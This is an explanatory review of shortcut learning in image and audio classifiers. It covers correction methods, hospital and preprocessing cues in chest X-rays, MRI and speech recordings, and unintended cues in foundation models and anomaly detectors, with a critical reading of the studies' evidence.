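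The researchers counted how many predictions the projection changed on the Adience test photographs. "Errors corrected" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "right answers lost" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

| Layer | Men: errors corrected | Men: right answers lost | Women: errors corrected | Women: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
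| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The projection corrected a larger share of the network's wrong answers than it spoiled of its right ones. Overall accuracy still fell because the network had been right 94.02% of the time, so there were far more right answers to spoil than errors to correct. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, with the same error rate for both, the layer 10 projection would correct about three errors and introduce about six.

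Accuracy can fall slightly even when the correction works, because collars are a useful cue in the test photographs too. The corrected errors are not good evidence that it worked, since the projection corrected the most errors at layer 0, where the direction did not represent collars. Some of the network's errors were by a narrow margin, and almost any disturbance can reverse a decision that close.

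### Five correction methods on the same data

Because each group of researchers tests its own method on its own data, it is difficult to know which works best. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the same networks:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which every group of images is the same size.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
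- Projective ClArC works as above, but with a short round of fine-tuning afterwards.
- RR-ClArC adds the penalty on sensitivity to a CAV.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates a slightly altered copy of each image that changes the network's answer. A teacher then decides whether the right answer has really changed. If it has not, the copy joins the training data with its original label.

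Suppose a network has learned to recognise smiles by a watermark. CFKD might darken the watermark on a photograph of a person who is not smiling, and the network would classify the altered photograph as "smiling". The teacher rejects this classification, so the network gets a new training example with a dark watermark and no smile.

The study used five datasets, each with two classes and one cue. Squares contains simple artificial images in which background brightness is the cue. Two others contain photographs of celebrities. The task in one is to recognise smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue, and the task in the other is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. The last two contain microscope images, one of breast-cancer tissue with the hospital's colour cast as the cue, and one of ovarian follicles with their size as the cue.

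Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Every dataset except the follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images and came in two versions. In the first version, 98% of the images in one class had the cue, compared with 2% in the other, so each rare group, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, had only eight training and two validation images. In the second, half the images in one class had the cue, and only one group was rare. With the follicles, this made nine tests.

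They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue, then averaged the four results. A network that relied only on the cue in the first version would score about 50%. The uncorrected networks averaged 64.7% over the nine tests. The table gives the averages after correction, calculated from the study's results when the methods had correct cue labels.

| Method | Labels for the cue | Average accuracy | Smallest and largest change |
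|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | For a balanced set with every group | 68.8% | −1.2 to +10.2 points |
| Group DRO | For all training and validation images | 71.3% | +0.3 to +17.3 |
| Projective ClArC | For a representative sample | 75.2% | +0.9 to +27.5 |
| RR-ClArC | For a representative sample | 78.9% | −0.3 to +28.5 |
| CFKD | None, but it needs a teacher | 84.1% | 0.0 to +43.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and was the only method that clearly helped with blond hair. But it also had the most outside help. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender instead used a network they had trained on balanced data, which already solved the task without the cue. The other methods had no access to such a network. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the result would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

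The comparison also put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen before, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare. On most datasets, the network already classified all the retraining images correctly, so it could learn almost nothing from them. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the cue, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training.

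Someone also has to supply the labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy and got nearly perfect labels only for Squares. For blond hair, they got no usable labels, partly because SpRAy grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. In the watermark dataset, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

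Poor labels reduced the benefit of most corrections. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% with correct labels but 68.8% with labels from SpRAy, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Part of the trouble was choosing each method's settings, because with only two validation images in each rare group, a setting could look good by chance. Even with correct labels for the follicles, where the groups were larger, the researchers chose a version of projective ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images, although a version with a different kind of CAV would have scored 81.1%.

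The study did not include ISIC, but the methods' data requirements show which of them would suit the plasters. If plasters occur only with moles, the dataset has no melanomas with plasters. DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group, so they could not be used without new photographs. The ClArC methods need only one class that has images both with and without the cue, and the moles provide this. CFKD could also work in principle by generating the missing pictures, but it would need many more of them for nine classes than for two.

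### Removing the cue from the training images with a dictionary

All five methods correct one network at a time, and the cue remains in the data for the next one to learn. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, propose removing the cue from the training images instead. Their method, DictXAI, represents each image as a sum of simple pieces from a fixed collection, called a dictionary. For handwritten digits, most of the pieces are short strokes. If the pieces are $d_1, \dots, d_K$, the method finds the amounts $\alpha_j$ that minimise

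$$\frac{1}{2} \left\| \sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

The first term keeps the sum close to the image $x$, and the second keeps the number of pieces small. A remainder holds whatever the pieces miss, so the network still receives exactly the original image. An explanation method such as LRP then divides the network's score among the pieces instead of the pixels. Subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$ from an image removes that piece.

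Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a watermark to every training image of a 6. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line that varied in position, or a small signature in the corner. They ranked the pieces by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the training images, and trained new networks. In the test images, watermarks appeared equally often on all ten digits, so a network that still relied on them would make mistakes.

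| Watermark | Dictionary pieces removed | Pixels removed with LRP | Accuracy below a network trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 |

The two removal columns give the share at which each method reached its best accuracy, and the last column refers to DictXAI. Removing pixels left grey areas with sharp edges, and the retrained networks still relied partly on the watermark. Removing dictionary pieces left only a faint trace of the watermark, and the digits looked natural.

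However, the researchers ranked the pieces using a mask that showed where the watermark was, so the test shows that DictXAI can cleanly remove a cue someone has already found, but not that it can find one. They also got the best results by trying many amounts of removal and comparing accuracy on the test images with evenly spread watermarks. A hospital that discovered plasters in its data would have no such test set unless it photographed other kinds of lesion with plasters beside them.

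## Hospital and processing cues in medical scans and recordings

X-rays, brain scans and voice recordings carry traces of the hospital, equipment and software that produced them. People often can't see or hear these traces. If a disease is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, the traces correlate with the disease.

### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The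 labelling there was also more liberal, since reports counted as positive if the radiologist named pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
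|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the joint test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Recognising the hospital can't help when all the test images come from the same one. It helps a great deal on the joint set, where about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking these images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH and ties counted as half right, gives an AUC of about $(0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86$. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

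They then trained a second network to recognise the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. To find out which parts of an image gave the hospital away, they divided the network's last convolutional layer into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computed a separate prediction for each cell:

$$P_{ij}(\text{NIH}) = \frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{MSH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{IU}}}}$$

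Here $Y_{ij}$ is the score that the features in cell $(i, j)$ give to each hospital system. With scores of 5 for NIH and 1 for each of the others, the cell predicts NIH with a probability of 96%. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, and in individual images the heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, since most of the other cells also identified the hospital.

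Later accounts often miss that these heatmaps came from the network that recognised hospitals. Delzer and Bender, for example, write that a pneumonia network based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. Zech and colleagues showed that such markers were available and that hospital identity affected the pneumonia predictions, but they did not test whether removing the token from an X-ray changed the pneumonia score.

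Their best evidence comes from an experiment on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
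| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on the joint test set the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. The AUC for Indiana seems to fall, though the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals overlap widely.

For the same reason, it is unclear whether the cue made the original network worse at other hospitals. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so the additional data may have helped it. The clearer harm is that the joint test score was misleading. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, this network would raise a false alarm for 29% of the healthy X-rays in the joint set but for 77% of those in Indiana. (Here "healthy" means only that the X-ray had no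 pneumonia label.)

Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

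### COVID-19 X-rays from two separate sources

In Zech and colleagues' data, both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, however, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset to examine what networks learned from it. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

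Their first dataset took its negative images from the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. Its positive images came from 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The second dataset was meant to be fairer, with both kinds of image from Spain's Valencia region. But its negative images still came from a single hospital and its positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

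DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, so collecting the images in one region had not removed the problem.

A fall like this can happen even if a model hasn't learned dataset artifacts. X-rays in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal on an X-ray. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained after this change, and also when they used simpler models.

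To find the cues, they made heatmaps with expected gradients. Unlike integrated gradients, which gives no relevance to black pixels if its baseline is a black image, this method averages over many baselines $x'$ drawn from a set $D$, in this case X-rays without COVID-19:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

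The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the collections, and arrows drawn on figures from scientific papers. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19. The researchers attribute this to differences in how patients stood and which way the X-rays passed through them.

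They also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that turns negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. Converting an image in both directions has to reproduce the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The CycleGAN made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of the disease, but it also altered the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually gave the converted images the opposite label. This shows that the conversion changed most of the features the classifiers relied on, but not how much each change mattered.

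DeGrave and colleagues edited single features of X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image placed in the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image placed in the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
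| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

An increase of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. The random patches are a good control, because any pasted patch can disturb a network. These results are for individual images, so they show that the markers can have a large effect, but not how much of the lost accuracy the markers explain.

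### The outline of the brain in Alzheimer's scans

A cue can also come from software meant to remove irrelevant information. Before training a network on MRI scans of the head, researchers often use skull-stripping, in which a program picks out the brain and turns everything else black. This prevents the network from using the skull or neck, but it gives the brain a sharp artificial edge. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) warned that networks might use this edge, and that stripping programs can themselves be biased by the patient group they process.

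Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested this on ADNI, a widely used collection of scans. They chose 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data. They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, four of which had the skull removed. Some versions kept their shades of grey, and others were reduced to black and white using a brightness threshold, which removes the texture of the tissue. A higher threshold turns more of the image black.

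| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The thresholds are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped brain is close to a plain white silhouette, yet the network still classified 78.1% of these scans correctly. The shades of grey therefore added little to its accuracy once the skull was removed.

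Accuracy was stable only across the stripped scans and the version with the skull at the highest threshold, although Tinauer and colleagues describe it as stable across all versions. Of their 600 statistical comparisons with the stripped grey scans, 120 showed a significant difference, and 100 of those involved the other three versions with the skull. The individual accuracy figures are also uncertain by several points because each test set contained only about 54 people.

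LRP heatmaps were consistent with this. For skull-stripped grey scans, the relevance lay mostly along the edge of the brain. These heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.58 with those for the silhouettes, but a correlation of only 0.13 with those for grey scans with the skull.

Whether this is an error depends on what the edge represents. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already measure brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, to help diagnose it. A network that uses the outline may be detecting this shrinkage. On scans with the skull, the network reached 78.0% at the highest threshold without any artificial edge, which supports this reading. That threshold makes the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus stand out. Skull-stripping may likewise help mainly by making real differences in shape easier to detect.

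The edge could also contain errors from the stripping program. If the program cuts slightly too deep in shrunken brains, for instance, the network could learn to rely on that error. The eight versions cannot rule this out because the same program drew all the outlines. The researchers also warped every brain to fit a standard template, which removes some size differences and makes the outline a poor measure of volume.

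To find out, researchers could redraw the outlines by hand or with a different program and test the same network again. They could also trim every brain scan with one common mask, so that the outline is the same for everyone, and see how far accuracy falls.

The preprint of the study, *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025), reported a "previously undiscovered Clever Hans effect" in the dataset. The journal version still describes shortcut learning, but it calls volume an artificially introduced "yet well-established" feature. The later wording is closer to the evidence. The sharp edge is an artifact of preprocessing, but the shape it traces is probably at least partly a real sign of the disease.

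Higher accuracy alone does not show that skull-stripping has improved a classifier. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2025), skull-stripping raised an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to the removal of irrelevant features. Tinauer and colleagues saw a larger rise and interpreted it as a warning.

### Diagnoses from silence

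Sound recordings suit this kind of test better than scans because an experimenter can remove nearly all of the relevant content. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) did this with five collections of clinical speech in *All I Hear is Noise?*. They were following up on work by Liu and colleagues, who had detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in another collection.

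Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the parts where speech-detection software found no speech. No speaker was in both the training and the test data. They measured performance by weighted F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table gives the results for wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model whose internal features the classifiers took as input.

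| Collection | Task | Speakers | First second | Full recording | Non-speech parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

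The clearest warning about a diagnosis comes from TORGO, where the classifier did slightly better without the speech than with it. With a second set of features the gap was wider, with scores of 0.90 without speech and 0.82 with it. The first second of 85% of the TORGO recordings also contained no speech. However, these scores depend on very few speakers, since a fifth of the 15 is only three people.

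The results for the other collections are less clear. Only 24% of the DAIC-WOZ participants were depressed, so a classifier that always answers "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with the same balance. The scores from silence and from the full interview were both 0.74, not far above that. In MDVR-KCL, the non-speech parts were of little use in this test, although they scored 0.87 with another set of features after noise reduction. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma classified where each recording was made. The result shows that the site can be identified from the recordings, which would matter if a collection recorded patients and healthy people in different places.

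Silence can also contain genuine signs of illness, such as laboured breathing. The detection software may have missed some faint or slurred speech, which would be more common among people with dysarthria. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the cues or show that those cues account for all of the classifiers' performance.

They found the problem by restricting the input, and only then computed Shapley values on TORGO to explain the classifier's decisions. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Loudness had the highest value. It was a plausible cue because it depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the voice. But when they equalised the loudness of the recordings and retrained the classifier, it scored 0.83 on full recordings and 0.92 on the non-speech parts,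 no lower than before. Loudness was therefore a feature that the classifier used but did not need to reach these scores.

Jouaiti and Ma cite a comparable test by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models classified the images just as well.

### Heatmaps and tests at other hospitals

In both X-ray studies, researchers first noticed a problem from the models' scores on data from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues compared hospitals before they looked for the cues that identified each one. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and colleagues, who audited hundreds of models, also saw accuracy fall before they looked for cues. The heatmaps suggested possible cues, such as the position of the shoulders, that would have been difficult to guess from a score. The marker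 exchange then confirmed one of them.

The only harm that any of these studies measured was the loss of accuracy on external data. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave and colleagues worked, warned that such cues could lead to wrong diagnoses in clinics. That concern is reasonable, but DeGrave and colleagues tested stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the results. The heatmaps and altered inputs for the Alzheimer's scans give reason to question the use of the brain's outline, but they do not show that using it makes diagnoses worse.

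An external test, like an ordinary test set, can miss a network's reliance on a cue if both hospitals share that cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their two datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help them predict COVID-19 if more men than women had it. Some of the accuracy that remained in the external test may therefore also have come from cues. They conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of disease, though they did not measure the share directly.

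Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that a network could use to pass a test at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) show one. A network that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung would score well where patients have already been treated, but in an emergency department it could miss the people who still need a tube. A heatmap might reveal this, and a test restricted to untreated patients would.

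A network's score on external data can also fall or rise for reasons unrelated to cues. Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained on carelessly labelled images might do better on an external set if a doctor had chosen clear examples for it.

Some newer methods check the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that cue. The method found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain cues that nobody tested for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that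 screens large collections and suggests images for a person to review. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use.

Commercial products need the same scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) tested one on 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The AUC was 0.923, and the product flagged 95.4% of the patients in whom two radiologists saw signs of pneumonia and 34% of the others. This is better evidence than a developer's own test set, but it does not rule out unintended cues. If the sickest patients had portable scans, for example, a product that responded to the type of scanner would appear more accurate. Comparing its scores for portable and fixed scanners, among patients with the same radiologists' findings, would help reveal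 this.

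## Cues in pretrained foundation models

Most of the models in the earlier cases learned a single task from labelled examples. A foundation model instead learns from a large, general collection of data without labels for any particular task, and developers then build many other models on it. In the tests on faces and ImageNet photographs, pretraining reduced networks' dependence on unintended cues. But models built on the same pretrained model can share its weaknesses.

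A foundation model turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, its representation. For a new task, developers often leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on these numbers. If the representation of a chest X-ray records any printed text in detail but contains little about the lungs, the classifier cannot recover the missing information. It will probably rely on the text if the text correlates with the diagnosis.

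During pretraining, nobody can tell whether a feature is an unintended cue, because that depends on the task the model is later used for. A representation that emphasises faces is useful for sorting a photo album by person but not for telling species of fish apart.

### Explaining why two images count as similar

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for cues in the foundation model itself. A version of this preprint appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

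LRP normally starts from the score for a class, but a foundation model has no classes. The researchers started instead from the similarity between two images, which they measured by multiplying the matching numbers in their representations and adding up the results:

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to divide each number $\Phi_k$ among the pixels of its own image. It then multiplies the shares from the two images:

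$$R_{pq} = \sum_k R_p^{(k)}(x)\, R_q^{(k)}(x')$$

Here $R_{pq}$ is the amount that pixel $p$ in one image and pixel $q$ in the other jointly contribute to the similarity.

Suppose the model represents one X-ray by the numbers 3 and 1 and another by 2 and 2. Their similarity is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. LRP traces the 3 in the first X-ray to a printed label (2 units) and a rib (1 unit), and traces all of the first 2 in the other X-ray to a printed label. The two labels contribute $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the similarity, and the rib and the label contribute $1 \times 2 = 2$. If the second number comes entirely from the lungs in both X-rays, the lungs contribute the remaining 2. Half of the similarity is therefore due to both images having a printed label.

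### X-ray annotations, truck logos and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. In two example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the model's similarity score came from text-like annotations in both images.

The researchers also trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the NIH collection correctly, but wrongly flagged 40% (about 10 of 25) of the negative images from a more varied GitHub collection as COVID-19. They attribute these false alarms to the foundation model's reliance on text.

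That is plausible, but the labelled data had the same flaw as the early COVID-19 datasets. All the positive training images came from GitHub, while 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from NIH. A classifier built on any representation could have learned to tell the two collections apart. The researchers report no other foundation model's results on this task, so it is hard to separate PubMedCLIP's effect from that of the labelled data.

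Their tests on ImageNet photographs are more informative because they compared four models with the same ResNet-50 design. CLIP had learned from captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins had learned to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. The fourth model, trained on labels, served as a baseline. For each model, the researchers trained one classifier to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and another to distinguish 16 kinds of fish.

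In the BiLRP explanations, CLIP's similarity between two images of garbage trucks came from a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck. For pictures of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish.

To test the logo, the researchers added it to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the species. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

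| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points, as the explanations had suggested. Because the pictures were otherwise unchanged, this is good evidence that the logo caused the drop.

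The fish results are harder to interpret because the second test used a different selection of pictures, which may have been more difficult. The baseline lost 2.0 points on them. CLIP lost only slightly more, 2.7 points, although its explanations had highlighted faces. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, so it probably depended on the people.

These differences matter for the warning in the announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, that the effect can spread to every specialised model built on a compromised foundation model. It does not have to spread, because a classifier can give little weight to a feature that the representation emphasises, provided the representation also contains enough useful information.

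Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the cues more to the way the models learn than to the data. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most random crops, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can easily match two crops by recognising the person. Text and faces often help CLIP identify the right caption. This explanation fits the results, but CLIP also learned from different data, captioned pictures from the internet. Training all three methods on the same pictures would give a fairer comparison.

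To correct CLIP, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. Editing the foundation model saves developers from repeating the correction for every new classifier. However, the edit could harm a classifier that needs to read shop signs, and the researchers report the corrected model's accuracy only for trucks.

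### Image resizing and missed factory defects

Some models learn only what normal examples look like and give each new input an anomaly score. Manufacturers use these models because defects are rare and varied. Kauffmann and colleagues studied such models on MVTec-AD, a collection of product photographs whose training images show only intact items.

Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new photograph $x$ with the training photographs $u_1, \dots, u_N$, pixel by pixel:

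$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_j e^{-\gamma \|x - u_j\|^2} \right)$$

The score is low if at least one training photograph is close to $x$. To explain the score, LRP first divides it among the training photographs $u_j$ in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \|x - u_j\|^2}$, so the closest ones receive most of it. With $\gamma = 1$ and two training photographs at squared distances of 10 and 14, the closer one receives 98% of the score.

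LRP then divides each photograph's share among the pixels. To find out whether the score came from broad shapes or fine detail, the researchers also rewrote the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. Suppose $x$ is brighter than the closest photograph by 3 in one pixel and by 1 in the next, so the squared distance is $9 + 1 = 10$. This difference is the sum of a coarse pattern, in which both pixels are brighter by 2, and a fine pattern, in which the first pixel is brighter by 1 and the second is darker by 1. The coarse pattern contributes $4 + 4 = 8$ to the squared distance, and the fine pattern contributes $1 + 1 = 2$.

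Most of the relevance in the real photographs lay on the defects, but a considerable part lay on the background and came from fine detail. As a test, the researchers therefore replaced the original software's fast method for shrinking the photographs, which leaves jagged edges and grain, with one that smooths them. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five products. PatchCore is a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

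| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur added | Smoother, with blur added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new images were of better quality. Smoothing removes fine detail, which lowers every anomaly score. In the two-pixel example, the squared distance would fall from 10 to 8, and a detector with its threshold at 9 would miss the defect. Blurring the images before they reached the detector prevented most of the loss.

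The factory might also catch some of the missed defects if it lowered the threshold. The F1 scores do not show how much of the loss came from an outdated threshold and how much from a weaker ability to tell defective products from intact ones.

The preprint claims to show "for the first time" that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in anomaly detection. Every detector in that study relied on the wrong features in some cases, each in a different way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

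### Searching a network for named concepts

A foundation model can also help to find cues in other networks. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced a method for searching a network's neurons by typing in a phrase such as "watermark". It works in three steps:

1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most strongly, and crop each one to the part responsible. For ImageNet, 30 images were enough.
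2. Pass the crops through a foundation model similar to CLIP and average their representations. The result, $\vartheta$, stands for whatever the crops have in common.
3. Pass the phrase through the same foundation model, which gives similar representations to pictures and text that match, and look for the neurons closest to it.

The match between a phrase and a neuron is

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{phrase}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta)$$

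where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\vartheta_{\text{empty}}$ is the representation of an empty text. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text, the match is 0.08. A separate LRP-based method measures how relevant each neuron is to a class.

Dreyer and colleagues audited how a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels recognises an ox. Many of the relevant neurons matched sensible phrases from a list, such as "curved horns". Others matched nothing on the list, so the researchers looked at the images that activated them and found neurons that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. The paper describes the method as "operating without human input", but in this case a person had to identify the cues missing from the list.

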